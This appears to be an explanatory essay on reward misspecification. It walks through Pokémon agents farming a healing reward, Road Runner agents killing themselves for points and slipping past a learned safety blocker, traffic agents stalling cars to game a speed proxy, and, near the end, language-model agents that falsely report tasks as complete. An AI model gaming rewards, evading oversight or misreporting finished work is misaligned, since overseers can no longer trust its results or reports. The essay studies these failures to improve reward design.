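Choosing a Pokémon completes an event, which earns 2. One step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 2 × (1 − 0.997) = 0.006. Beating Brock also earns 2, but Pleines and colleagues put it more than 3,000 steps away on average, about nine times the effective horizon of 333 steps. At the moment of choice it is worth

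2 × 0.997^3000 = 0.00024

So even if Squirtle were certain to beat Brock and Charmander were certain to lose, the agent would lose about 25 times as much reward from the delay as it would gain from the victory. For the victory to outweigh the delay, the reward for beating Brock would have to be about 49 instead of 2.

The distance may be greater still. In the researchers' results, agents that chose their own Pokémon took 6,485 steps from the start of the game to beat Brock. Pleines and colleagues tried four discount factors before settling on 0.997, and the calculation comes out very differently for each:

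| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Cost of one step's delay | Brock, 3,000 steps away | Brock, 6,485 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.006 | 0.00024 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.003 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.078 |

At 0.9995, Squirtle would be worth the extra step if it raised the chance of beating Brock by one or two percentage points.

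These figures leave out the rewards the agent earns before the gym for exploring, gaining levels and beating other trainers, all of which the extra step also delays. Squirtle is the better choice if it raises the discounted total of all later rewards by more than 0.3%. If it improved the chance of winning a battle 300 steps away by five percentage points, that would be worth 0.05 × 2 × 0.997^300, or about 0.04, which would easily outweigh the delay. The arithmetic therefore shows that the fight with Brock has almost no influence on the choice, but not that Charmander is optimal under this reward function.

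The training method made the connection even harder to learn. It adjusted the agent after each stretch of 2,048 steps, and a stretch that included the choice normally ended long before the gym. Anything that happened after that stretch could affect the choice only through the agent's estimate of future reward.

Charmander does appear to be a handicap. When the researchers removed the healing reward, which had distorted some of the results, agents that had to start with Charmander took 11,694 steps to beat Brock, compared with 5,497 for Squirtle.

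Pleines and colleagues suggest letting the agent plan in larger units, so that choosing a Pokémon would be a single action however many button presses it took. All three choices would then earn their reward equally soon. The researchers add that learning such units from scratch is difficult.

### A reward for getting hurt and healed

Agents that had to start with Bulbasaur ran into a different problem. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed restores its health during a battle. In Mt. Moon, the agents used it against wild Zubats, which heal themselves with a similar move, so the battles became almost endless and Bulbasaur kept regaining health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agents took it to a Pokémon Center and collected another healing reward.

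These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 times for the baseline agent. They reached Mt. Moon in 94% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City on the other side.

The healing term gives a reward when health rises and subtracts nothing when it falls. A Pokémon that loses half its health and regains it has made no progress, but the agent has earned 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.997, repeating this cycle forever would be worth about 7.7 if each cycle took 50 steps, while an event 1,000 steps away would be worth 0.10.

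A higher discount factor probably wouldn't have helped. Bulbasaur agents trained without the healing reward completed about six more events and visited about 2,500 more positions per episode than the agents in the loop. Under the full reward function, that progress would have earned about 25 more reward. The agents in the loop healed about 390 more times. Even without discounting, and ignoring small differences in levels, those heals earned more than 25 if each restored just 3% of a Pokémon's health. The loop therefore very likely earned more reward than getting through the cave would have, which makes this a misspecified reward rather than a learning failure.

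Some other agents repeated a version of the loop near Pallet Town, where they fought wild Pokémon and went back to the player's mother, who heals the player's Pokémon for free. Pleines and colleagues saw this in at least one of the five runs for each of three setups: with Charmander, with a free choice of Pokémon, and with a neural network with memory.

Averages partly hide such a run. Agents that chose their own Pokémon beat Brock in 79% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four runs in which the agent beat Brock 99% of the time and one in which it never did would produce those figures.

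### What happened without the healing reward

Removing the healing reward ended these loops but made most of the other agents worse. The table shows results with and without the reward. The last column counts milestones after Viridian Forest, out of six.

| Agent | Reached Cerulean City (with / without) | Beat Misty (with / without) | Later milestones (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle (baseline) | 85% / 91% | 27% / 7% | 3.2 / 2.9 |
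| Squirtle, faster text and no battle animations | 93% / 73% | 33% / 12% | 3.4 / 2.8 |
| Free choice | 75% / 45% | 29% / 1% | 2.6 / 2.4 |
| Charmander | 53% / 88% | 2% / 0% | 2.1 / 2.7 |
| Bulbasaur | 0% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 1.9 / 2.2 |

With five runs each and large differences between runs, the smaller gaps could be chance. Part of the explanation, however, is that agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers without the healing reward. The baseline agent's visits fell from 19 per episode to 0.04. Agents blacked out eight to ten times per episode, and if they hadn't visited a Center, each blackout sent them back to Pallet Town.

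So the healing reward had a useful side effect, which was to move the agent's restart point forward. A designer could keep this effect and remove the loop by rewarding only the first visit to each Center. Potential-based shaping, which here means subtracting about as much for lost health as the agent earns for regained health, would also stop the loop. But it would give the agent no lasting reason to visit a Center unless the visit helped it earn other rewards.

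Removing the level reward produced the best results. The Squirtle agent then averaged 4.6 of the seven milestones instead of 4.2, and it completed all seven in 3% of episodes. It ran away from most wild Pokémon, which did little harm because battles against trainers gave it enough experience. But it had only 1.6 Pokémon on average, compared with 3.5 for the baseline, and Pleines and colleagues warn that lacking a varied and well-trained team becomes a serious obstacle later in the game. A designer who judged the level reward only on the first fifth of the game would remove it, which might make the agent do worse later.

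The event reward also treats a gym badge as no more important than any other event. It gives 2 for a badge and 2 for accepting an optional potion from a passer-by. The player can move on to the next city without beating the gym leader Misty, and agents often did. Her Pokémon are also hard to beat, which explains part of the low success rate against her.

### Rewards for seeing something new

Without the navigation reward, agents reached no milestones and visited only 35 positions per episode, compared with about 4,300 for the baseline. Progress still earned rewards, with 2 for every event on the way, but the agents hardly ever came across those events by chance. The navigation reward largely fixed this learning failure.

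Too much navigation reward was almost as bad. With ten times the baseline amount, agents averaged 1.04 milestones and beat Brock in 4% of episodes. They earned about 164 reward per episode from new positions and at most 33 from all events combined, compared with about 21 and up to 104 in the baseline.

A far-sighted agent would still have had a reason to complete events, because each one added 2,048 steps for exploring. But those steps came at the end of the episode, at least 10,000 steps after the start, and a discount factor of 0.997 shrinks any reward that far away to almost nothing. When Pleines and colleagues instead gave the agent a fixed 81,920 steps, the agent with the larger navigation reward did reach Cerulean City, though it avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring.

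Peter Whidden, one of the paper's co-authors, had run into a different problem with an exploration reward for his own Pokémon agent, which became famous through a 2023 video with more than 7.5 million views. He told Dharna and colleagues that his first reward function rewarded new screens. A program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen. Whenever the current screen was not similar to any of them, the program rewarded the agent and stored that screen.

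The agent soon left the house but then stayed in one part of the first town. The changing combinations of moving water, flowers and people there kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward more easily by standing there than by walking to the next town.

The program rewarded each stored screen only once, but the animations produced too many different screens for this to help. If three people could each stand in 20 places and the scenery had four phases of movement, the same spot could produce 20 × 20 × 20 × 4 = 32,000 different screens. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Pleines and colleagues avoided it by rewarding new map positions, which the animations don't affect.

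The novelty reward also gave Whidden's agent no reason to fight. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that the agent ran from every battle until he added another reward. The agent eventually beat Brock but, according to the same article, had not found the second gym after 50,000 hours of play.

A reward for movement is riskier than either kind of exploration reward. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) found that their early agents paced between two tiles to collect small movement rewards. Their published reward function still gives 0.2 for each tile moved, so without penalties 250 steps of pacing would earn 50, as much as winning the first battle against the player's rival. They added penalties for repetition, and the share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. The drop partly reflects the design of the penalties, which target the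 same repeated visits and button patterns that define a loop. On separate tasks, the resulting agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the tall grass outside town in 60% and won the first battle in 50%.

### Bill's house and the small tree

Some of the failures in Cerulean City have little to do with the reward. To help Bill, the player has to do three simple things in his house in order, and leaving too early resets the sequence. The agent that played with faster text reached the house in 71% of episodes but finished the quest in only 19%. An agent with memory, whose network carries information from one step to the next, reached the house in 49% and finished the quest in 48%.

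| Agent | Reached Bill's house | Finished the quest | Finished, of those that got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster text, no memory | 71% | 19% | 27% |
| With memory | 49% | 48% | 98% |

Both agents had the same reward function and discount factor, so those settings cannot explain the difference. Memory is the likely reason, although the success rate of the agent with memory varied widely between its five runs. That agent also completed all seven milestones in 21% of episodes, far more often than any other agent. But each of its training runs took 24 days on ordinary processors, compared with about 36 hours for a normal run.

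Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a similar failure by Claude, Anthropic's language model. One of Claude's more promising attempts at the game ended because it didn't realise it had to talk to a character named Bill.

None of the trained agents got past the next obstacle, a small tree that blocks the way to the third gym. The player has to get an item that teaches the move Cut, have a Pokémon that can learn it, teach it through the menus, stand in front of the tree and use the move. Even if the last part took only ten exact button presses, an agent choosing among seven buttons at random would get them right about once in 280 million attempts. The reward function gives the agent no guidance towards any of these steps, though it doesn't discourage them. Pleines and colleagues think an extra reward for teaching the move would be necessary, and warn that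 every such addition creates new opportunities for unintended behaviour.

### How far later agents have got

*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025) later announced a reinforcement learning system that finishes the whole game with a neural network of under ten million parameters, which is small by current standards. A reader objected that, in some difficult areas, the reward function seemed to contain knowledge of the game. If so, the designers had solved part of the exploration problem themselves, much as an extra reward for Cut would have.

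Language models have also finished the game, without training on a reward function like this one. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, a near-identical version of the game, in 406 hours. GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, but those steps aren't comparable to single button presses. Each model used a harness, which is software that gives it information about the game and carries out its commands. The harnesses differed so much that Karten and colleagues consider the results incomparable. In their own contest, on the first part of Pokémon Emerald, no model made real progress without an elaborate harness. Anthropic has since shown its Claude Fable 5 finishing Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone.

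Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, language models have an advantage at the small tree because they have read walkthroughs of the game. The first Gemini run got much further than an early Claude model simply because Gemini had memorised that it could leave Cerulean City by cutting down a tree.

Earlier Claude models got stuck for other reasons. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one building because it considered items on the ground worthless, including the key it needed. Opus 4.6 stalled for months at a puzzle that involves pushing boulders onto switches. According to the post, the cause was its eyesight, but a commenter who watched the run says that it saw the switch and dismissed it as decoration. Either way, these look like failures of perception, memory and reasoning. There is no sign that the models were rewarded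 for stopping.

Karten and colleagues define the reward for their contest as 1 per milestone, with a discount factor of 1. An agent can't collect a milestone twice, and a distant one counts as much as a near one, so an agent would gain nothing from the healing loop or the bias towards Charmander. But this reward doesn't depend on speed, so the contest separately ranks agents that reach every milestone by their completion time.

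The newest models are still slower than people. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it. The human record is about 40,435 frames. At one decision every 24 frames, the agents of Pleines and colleagues that chose their own Pokémon took about 156,000 frames on average to beat Brock, close to Claude Opus 5's result. But they had practised this one game repeatedly, and the average includes only the episodes in which they beat him.

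## Agents that stop because carrying on costs reward

Designers often subtract a little reward at every step so that the agent finishes quickly. If the agent can end the episode without finishing the task, this penalty can make quitting the better choice. The boat in the lagoon never finished because it earned more reward by circling, whereas the agents in this section mostly stop or stand still to avoid losing reward.

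Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for reaching the goal and −5 for quitting. Without discounting, an agent k steps from the goal receives a total of 10 − k if it finishes and −5 if it quits.

| Steps to the goal | Finishing | Quitting | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5 | continue |
| 14 | −4 | −5 | continue |
| 15 | −5 | −5 | either |
| 20 | −10 | −5 | quit |

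To keep the agent going when the goal is 20 steps away, the designer could raise the penalty for quitting above 10, raise the reward for the goal above 15, or lower the penalty for each step below 0.75. Each change works only up to a certain number of steps, so the designer has to know how long the task can get.

Suppose an agent gets −1 for each step, +10 for finishing and −5 for quitting. If it knows the task will take 20 steps, it quits at once, because finishing would earn −10. It stops partway when the task turns out to be longer than it expected. If it expects 12 steps, it should set out, because finishing would earn −2. If it finds after six steps that a blocked path leaves 16 more, it should quit, because finishing from there would earn −6 and quitting earns −5. The six steps already taken make no difference, because it has lost that reward either way.

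Step penalties don't give an agent a reason to stop if it can't end the episode early. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent loses 100 by standing still but only 10 by finishing from 20 steps away. But many tasks can end in ways the designer never thought of as quitting, such as a crash, a death, or a language-model agent's message that its work is done.

A low discount factor can remove the incentive to quit. At 0.8, the discounted penalties for all future steps add up to no more than 5, so the agent gains nothing by quitting. But the effective horizon is only five steps, and a goal 20 steps away adds about 0.1 to the return, so a training algorithm has little to learn from.

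### When reaching the goal brings a penalty

A penalty meant to make an agent careful can cancel the reward for finishing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a method for getting agents to do their task without side effects such as breaking a vase. The method generates a set of random extra reward functions and estimates how much of each the agent could still earn. It penalizes actions that change these amounts compared with doing nothing. The penalty equals λ, a number the designer chooses, when an action leaves the agent unable to earn any of the extra rewards.

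Reaching the goal earns 1 but also ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn any of the extra rewards. It therefore pays the full penalty, and the last step is worth

1 − λ

Doing nothing brings no penalty. At the default λ of 0.67, the last step earns 0.33. At a λ of 1.5, the same step would lose 0.5, so the agent does better by waiting until time runs out. In their small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that when λ was above 1, agents never ended an episode by reaching the goal.

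They suggest that a designer can start with a large λ, which produces an idle agent, and lower it until the agent does the task. An idle agent is a safer starting point than one that breaks things, provided the designer notices why it is idle.

### Dying to avoid a harder level

An agent's skill also affects whether quitting earns more reward than continuing. In the first example, suppose ten steps remain and the agent reaches the goal with probability p, and otherwise fails after all ten steps. Continuing earns 10p − 10 on average, which is better than quitting only if p is above 0.5. A beginner agent that succeeds 30% of the time does better by quitting, but then it never gets the practice that would raise p.

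A similar problem occurs in Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird runs from a coyote. The player earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent kills itself on Level 1. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the level and earns more there than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

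The paper doesn't give point values, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the stretch the agent repeats by dying is worth 1,000 points, and in the same time a beginner earns 200 on Level 2 and a skilled player earns 1,500. Whenever the beginner survives into Level 2, its reward drops, so training makes it die more reliably. It then rarely reaches Level 2 and doesn't learn to play it well enough to earn 1,500.

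Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's behaviour lower its score even though a very different policy would score higher. If so, the agent would earn more by playing on, and the deaths are a learning failure. More training could fix this in principle, but only if the agent gets enough practice on Level 2.

To stop the deaths directly, a person watched an agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to kill it on Level 1. A neural network then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. Deaths were rare until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a new version of the exploit. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The network presumably failed to detect the danger because the agent's bird looked different there.

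The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training examples, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

Other agents weren't prevented from dying but were penalised for it. The penalty exceeded the best return of any agent by 15,000, so extra points could never make a death worthwhile. Deaths became much rarer but didn't stop, and agents sometimes got stuck in a policy that killed them quickly. A similar penalty in Pong also failed to stop the forbidden behaviour, and the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had avoided the penalty for long enough, further training eroded what it had learned about the penalty.

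### Driving or staying parked

A large enough penalty for crashing should make a self-driving car stay parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for the crash risk at which this happens under published reward functions. Under seven of the nine they could test, as mentioned earlier, even a certain crash earns more than staying parked. For the other two, the researchers calculated how often a trip has to succeed before driving pays:

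return from standing still = p × return from a successful trip + (1 − p) × return from a crash halfway

Here p is the probability of success at which driving and standing still are equally good.

One of the two reward functions comes from Isele and colleagues (2018), whose simulated car has to cross an intersection. It loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and earns 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds. A successful crossing then returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second limit returns −1. This gives

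p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Driving therefore earns more than standing still even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. The crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. Under the other reward function, the strictest of the nine, driving earns more as long as the car crashes less than once every 1.02 kilometres. By the researchers' rough estimate, a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes about 2,000 times less often than this stricter limit.

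The step cost is partly to blame, because it makes standing still more expensive as the time limit grows. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the same reward function gives these results without discounting:

| Step cost and time limit | Return from standing still | Crash risk below which driving pays |
|---|---|---|
| No step cost | 0 | 9% |
| 0.01 per step, 20 seconds | −1 | 17% |
| 0.01 per step, 60 seconds | −3 | 35% |
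| 0.01 per step, 202 seconds | −10.1 | 100% |

With a limit of 202 seconds, a car does as well by crashing halfway across the intersection as by waiting. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for intersections where the car's view is blocked, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the effect of a longer limit. If discounting applies at every 0.2-second step, the total penalty for standing still never exceeds 1, and the acceptable crash risk rises only from about 13% with a 20-second limit to about 17% with no limit.

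In another of the nine reward functions, by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), the car loses 0.1 every tenth of a second and 1 for leaving its lane, which also ends the episode. A car that stands still for the full 50 seconds loses 50, so a car stuck behind an obstacle would lose far less by steering out of its lane. A car with a clear road has no such incentive, because it earns 1,225 by completing the route.

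A higher collision penalty makes the reward stricter but can stop the car from learning. For Isele and colleagues' reward function to require driving even as safe as the drunk teenager's, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000. An agent that crashed on one trip in a thousand would then lose about 180 per trip on average, but only 1 if it stood still. That agent would do better to stay parked, though one that could drive more safely would not. Even with the penalty of 10, a beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −4.65 and does better by not moving.

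Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection to strict rewards, noting that published work has relied partly on low collision penalties to get agents to explore. They suggest starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In the second method, the reduced penalty counts as shaping and is gone before training ends. They don't test either method.

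They also show that a reward for progress can fail to reflect how often a car finishes its trips. Suppose a car earns the fraction of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. The researchers would rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

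A penalty for each time step can make stopping halfway the better choice. If the penalty is 0.01 per minute and the second half of the route takes 60 minutes in heavy traffic, the car gains 0.5 and loses 0.6 by carrying on. A reward given only at the destination would avoid this, but Knox and colleagues point out that some places along the way are more useful to a passenger than others.

### Holding cars back to raise the average speed

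A car can also stop because continuing its journey would lower the group's reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control some of the cars in a traffic simulation where a side road joins a highway. The true objective was a short average journey time with little acceleration, but the proxy replaced journey time with average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and left them there.

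Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway, one is waiting to merge, and each has three kilometres to go. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it waits for ten minutes, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second.

| Behaviour | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 28.0 m/s | 107 seconds |
| Wait | 28.6 m/s | at least 124 seconds |

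A stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, since its speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time keeps growing. With 14 cars on the highway instead of 20, the average speed would be the same whether the agent merged or waited, and with fewer the agent should merge. A designer who tested the proxy in light traffic might therefore miss the problem.

The experiment was part of a wider study of whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. Pan and colleagues built nine proxies across four simulated tasks, which also included setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

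- In misweighting, the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- In an ontological error, it uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed for lack of congestion.
- In an error of scope, it measures the right thing in only some places or at some times.

For each proxy, the researchers trained agents with networks of different sizes, the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. They then scored the agents by the true reward.

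| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | no |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Ontological | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | no |
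| Epidemic | No political cost | Ontological | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | no |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Ontological | no |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | yes |

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions. At a certain network size, the agent switched to different behaviour, such as stopping the cars. The reward function was the same for every size, so the small agents behaved well only because they hadn't found the behaviour that earned the most reward. A designer who tested the reward on a small network and then trained a larger one would see no gradual decline to warn them.

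Network size is only one measure of capability. In the traffic task, letting agents control acceleration more finely also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same proxy. In the epidemic task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information but reduced the true reward only slightly.

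These results show that greater capability can turn a hidden flaw into a failure, but not how often it will. The researchers designed the nine proxies themselves, and four of them led to no decline as networks grew. The insulin result also depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge it from the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment.

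Some agents also stood still in Riverraid. The game's second proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the proxy worked well. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running, which let them survive without shooting or flying anywhere.

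Comparing proxy and true reward over a few runs would have exposed the merging problem, because the two were negatively correlated. The same check could have misled elsewhere, since true reward also fell under proxies that had a strong positive correlation with it.

The researchers also tested three detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people have judged acceptable. In the merging task, the best detector gave a bad agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks the researchers tried.

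### Careers that end early

*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) measures whether an agent reaches the end of a task separately from how well it does along the way, because the low return of an episode that ends early doesn't show whether the agent had a reason to stop. The paper studies tasks in which damage builds up over time. Its main example is a simulated bricklayer who starts work at 16 and should continue until 65.

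Each step is a year, in which the agent divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work at each. Laying blocks earns the most reward but does the most damage to the knees. The career ends early if block-laying averages less than 15% of the agent's time over five years.

Twenty agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, all ended their careers this way, at an average age of 27.8. Their reward was never negative and was not discounted. Stopping early was a learning failure, because they could have collected reward for decades longer by continuing the required block-laying, which was also the highest-reward activity.

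Maass and Janzen give two reasons why the rule was hard to learn. The agents couldn't observe how they had divided their time in previous years, although the rule depended on it. They received a signal similar to pain, but it became informative only at a damage level of about 0.3, and their careers ended at 0.16.

The researchers then let agents train beyond the point where a career would normally end, with a penalty of 1 for each year in which they laid too few blocks. They call this "horizon access", though the task was no longer than before. When tested under the normal rules, these agents did slightly worse and stopped at an average age of 24.7. Half of them stopped at 21, the earliest age at which the rule could apply.

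Maass and Janzen conclude that the penalty made laying no blocks the best strategy, but their reward function doesn't support this. A year's work earns a reward of at most 1, so spending 15% of the year laying blocks gives up at most 0.15 and avoids a penalty of 1. A more likely problem is that the penalty is the same whether the agent spends 0% or 14% of its time laying blocks, so a small increase doesn't reduce it. The experiment shows that this form of extra training didn't help, but not that longer experience is harmful in general.

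Restricting the agents' choices produced complete careers. The researchers calculated a good division of time for each age by working backwards from the last year, and the agents learned only how hard to work. All ten reached 65, as did ten others without training beyond the usual exit, so the restriction alone was enough. But the prescribed division of time already satisfied the 15% rule, so the agents couldn't break it. A designer who doesn't know a safe restriction in advance can't use this method, and the researchers leave restrictions that don't rely on the calculated solution to future work.

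A second simulation, of a basketball player's 20-season career, showed the same pattern. Ordinary agents stopped at an average age of 22.6 and those with horizon access at 21.2, while all ten agents with a prescribed division of time finished. This is weaker support than an independent test would be, because both simulations use the same underlying program and training algorithm.

Agents could complete a career without managing it well. Eight of the ten restricted bricklayers worked at full effort from the first year and eased off as their knees wore out. Their final knee condition was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is undamaged, compared with 0.79 for the calculated solution. Maass and Janzen treat this gap as evidence of a lower return, but knee condition alone can't show that the hard-working agents earned less. An agent that never worked would keep its knees at 1 and earn nothing, and in a follow-up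 experiment one agent reached 0.85, better than the supposed optimum.

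## Language-model agents that stop before the work is done

Unlike the simulated bricklayers, whose careers ended when they broke a rule they couldn't observe, a language-model agent can end its task by declaring it finished. The agent writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command until it reports that the work is complete or runs out of time. Tests from 2026 show that many agents report completion too early. They don't show why, because they measure the agents' behavior, not what their training rewarded.

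### Forty-six tasks with a hidden verifier

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 46 tasks done through a computer's command line. The tasks include repairing a program that maps floods from satellite images, speeding up a database, reproducing a published experiment and playing Super Mario. Each run could last up to 90 minutes. On average, a run took 239 rounds of commands, used 9.8 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and cost about $11.

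The agent sees written instructions and, in the repair tasks, a few public checks. Most of the score comes from hidden checks, which the verifier runs after the agent has stopped. The hidden checks use harder inputs, with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, so an agent can pass every check it sees and still be far from done.

The verifier gives each subtask a score r between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into a weighted average:

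R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

The weights w are equal by default, but the final goal can count for more. Li and colleagues treat a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. The score doesn't fall with time or tokens used, so an agent can't raise it merely by stopping early.

Grok 4.5 solved 13 of the 46 tasks, more than any other model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved seven each, and two models solved none. The table shows the scores of all 782 runs.

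| Score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more (solved) | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

### Running out of time or stopping too soon

Li and colleagues report how 660 of the 732 unsolved runs ended. In 518, the agent was still working when time ran out. In 124, it had stopped by itself, and the remaining 18 failed because of errors in the harness around the model.

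Time-outs were therefore about four times as common as early exits, but this partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. They repeatedly ran one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the same 90-minute limit and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable. Most timed-out runs were far from complete, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. With more time, some of these agents might have finished, and others might have stopped early.

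Li and colleagues define a false finish as an early exit at a relatively high score, where the agent stops before its work satisfies the hidden verifier. They found 14 false finishes with a score of 0.75 or more. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped at 0.92 on the database task.

Kimi K2.6 behaved very differently. Its early exits came at an average score of 0.11, when almost all the work remained. The averages for Kimi K2.7 Code and MiniMax M3 were 0.51 and 0.42, and those for the other models lay between 0.22 and 0.39. Kimi K2.6 could do more than its early exits suggest, since it reached 0.94 on one task, though it solved none. Its runs lasted 92.5 minutes on average, slightly longer than the limit, so it probably made few early exits and the 0.11 may rest on a handful of runs. (The timings need some caution, because another model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes.)

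The researchers conclude that agents systematically overestimate how complete their work is. But the 14 false finishes make up only 11% of the early exits and less than 2% of all runs, and half come from one task.

### Seventy stages of legal work

In that task, the agent acts as an outside lawyer on four legal matters. It works through 70 stages, using about 600 documents, and submits answers that the verifier can grade automatically. Seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87, with about 20 minutes left.

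If every stage counts equally and each answer is either right or wrong, a score of 0.80 means 56 correct answers and 0.87 means about 61. An agent needs 67 to solve the task, so even the best of these seven was about six short.

The score alone doesn't show whether the agents stopped partway and skipped the missing stages, or answered all 70 stages and got some wrong. Wrong answers fit the narrow range of scores somewhat better, because all seven models could have failed the same difficult questions, whereas agents that gave up would probably have stopped at more varied points.

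The remaining 20 minutes might not have been enough to correct the mistakes. The agents had spent about one minute on each of the 70 stages. At that rate, an agent with nine wrong answers could recheck 20 answers, and if it picked them at random, it would find only two or three of the nine. To find six, it would need a good idea of which answers were doubtful.

Longer tasks also make it harder to judge whether everything is right. If each of 70 answers has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 70 are correct is 0.99^70, or 49%. An agent could have good reason to trust each answer and still be wrong to claim it made no mistakes. But this can't explain the legal task, where even the best of the seven agents lost about one answer in eight.

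### Reporting success without achieving it

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. In most of the incomplete runs, including all 87 by Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agent stopped early rather than running out of actions. Only 3% of the runs that stopped early contained no work. Agents clearly claimed to have completed the case in 717 summaries, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of correct claims, at 88%.

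*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim that it has finished a task when it has not. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false successes accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. The rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within each benchmark the paper studied. In some AppWorld runs, the agent had only read data and changed nothing before it claimed to be done. The confident closing messages often misled the language models that judged the runs.

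Agents make many false claims of success long before they are close to it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studies embodied agents, which control a body and have to report when they reach their goal. For the ten models it analyses in detail, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Correct reports came, on average, within two steps of reaching the goal. These agents resemble Kimi K2.6 more than they resemble the seven that stopped near the end of the legal task.

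### A loop that counted every change as progress

An agent can also keep working and mistake activity for progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to improve the sign-up pages of a web app over six cycles. In each cycle, the agent edited the pages and an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. The true objective was the number of simulated visitors who signed up.

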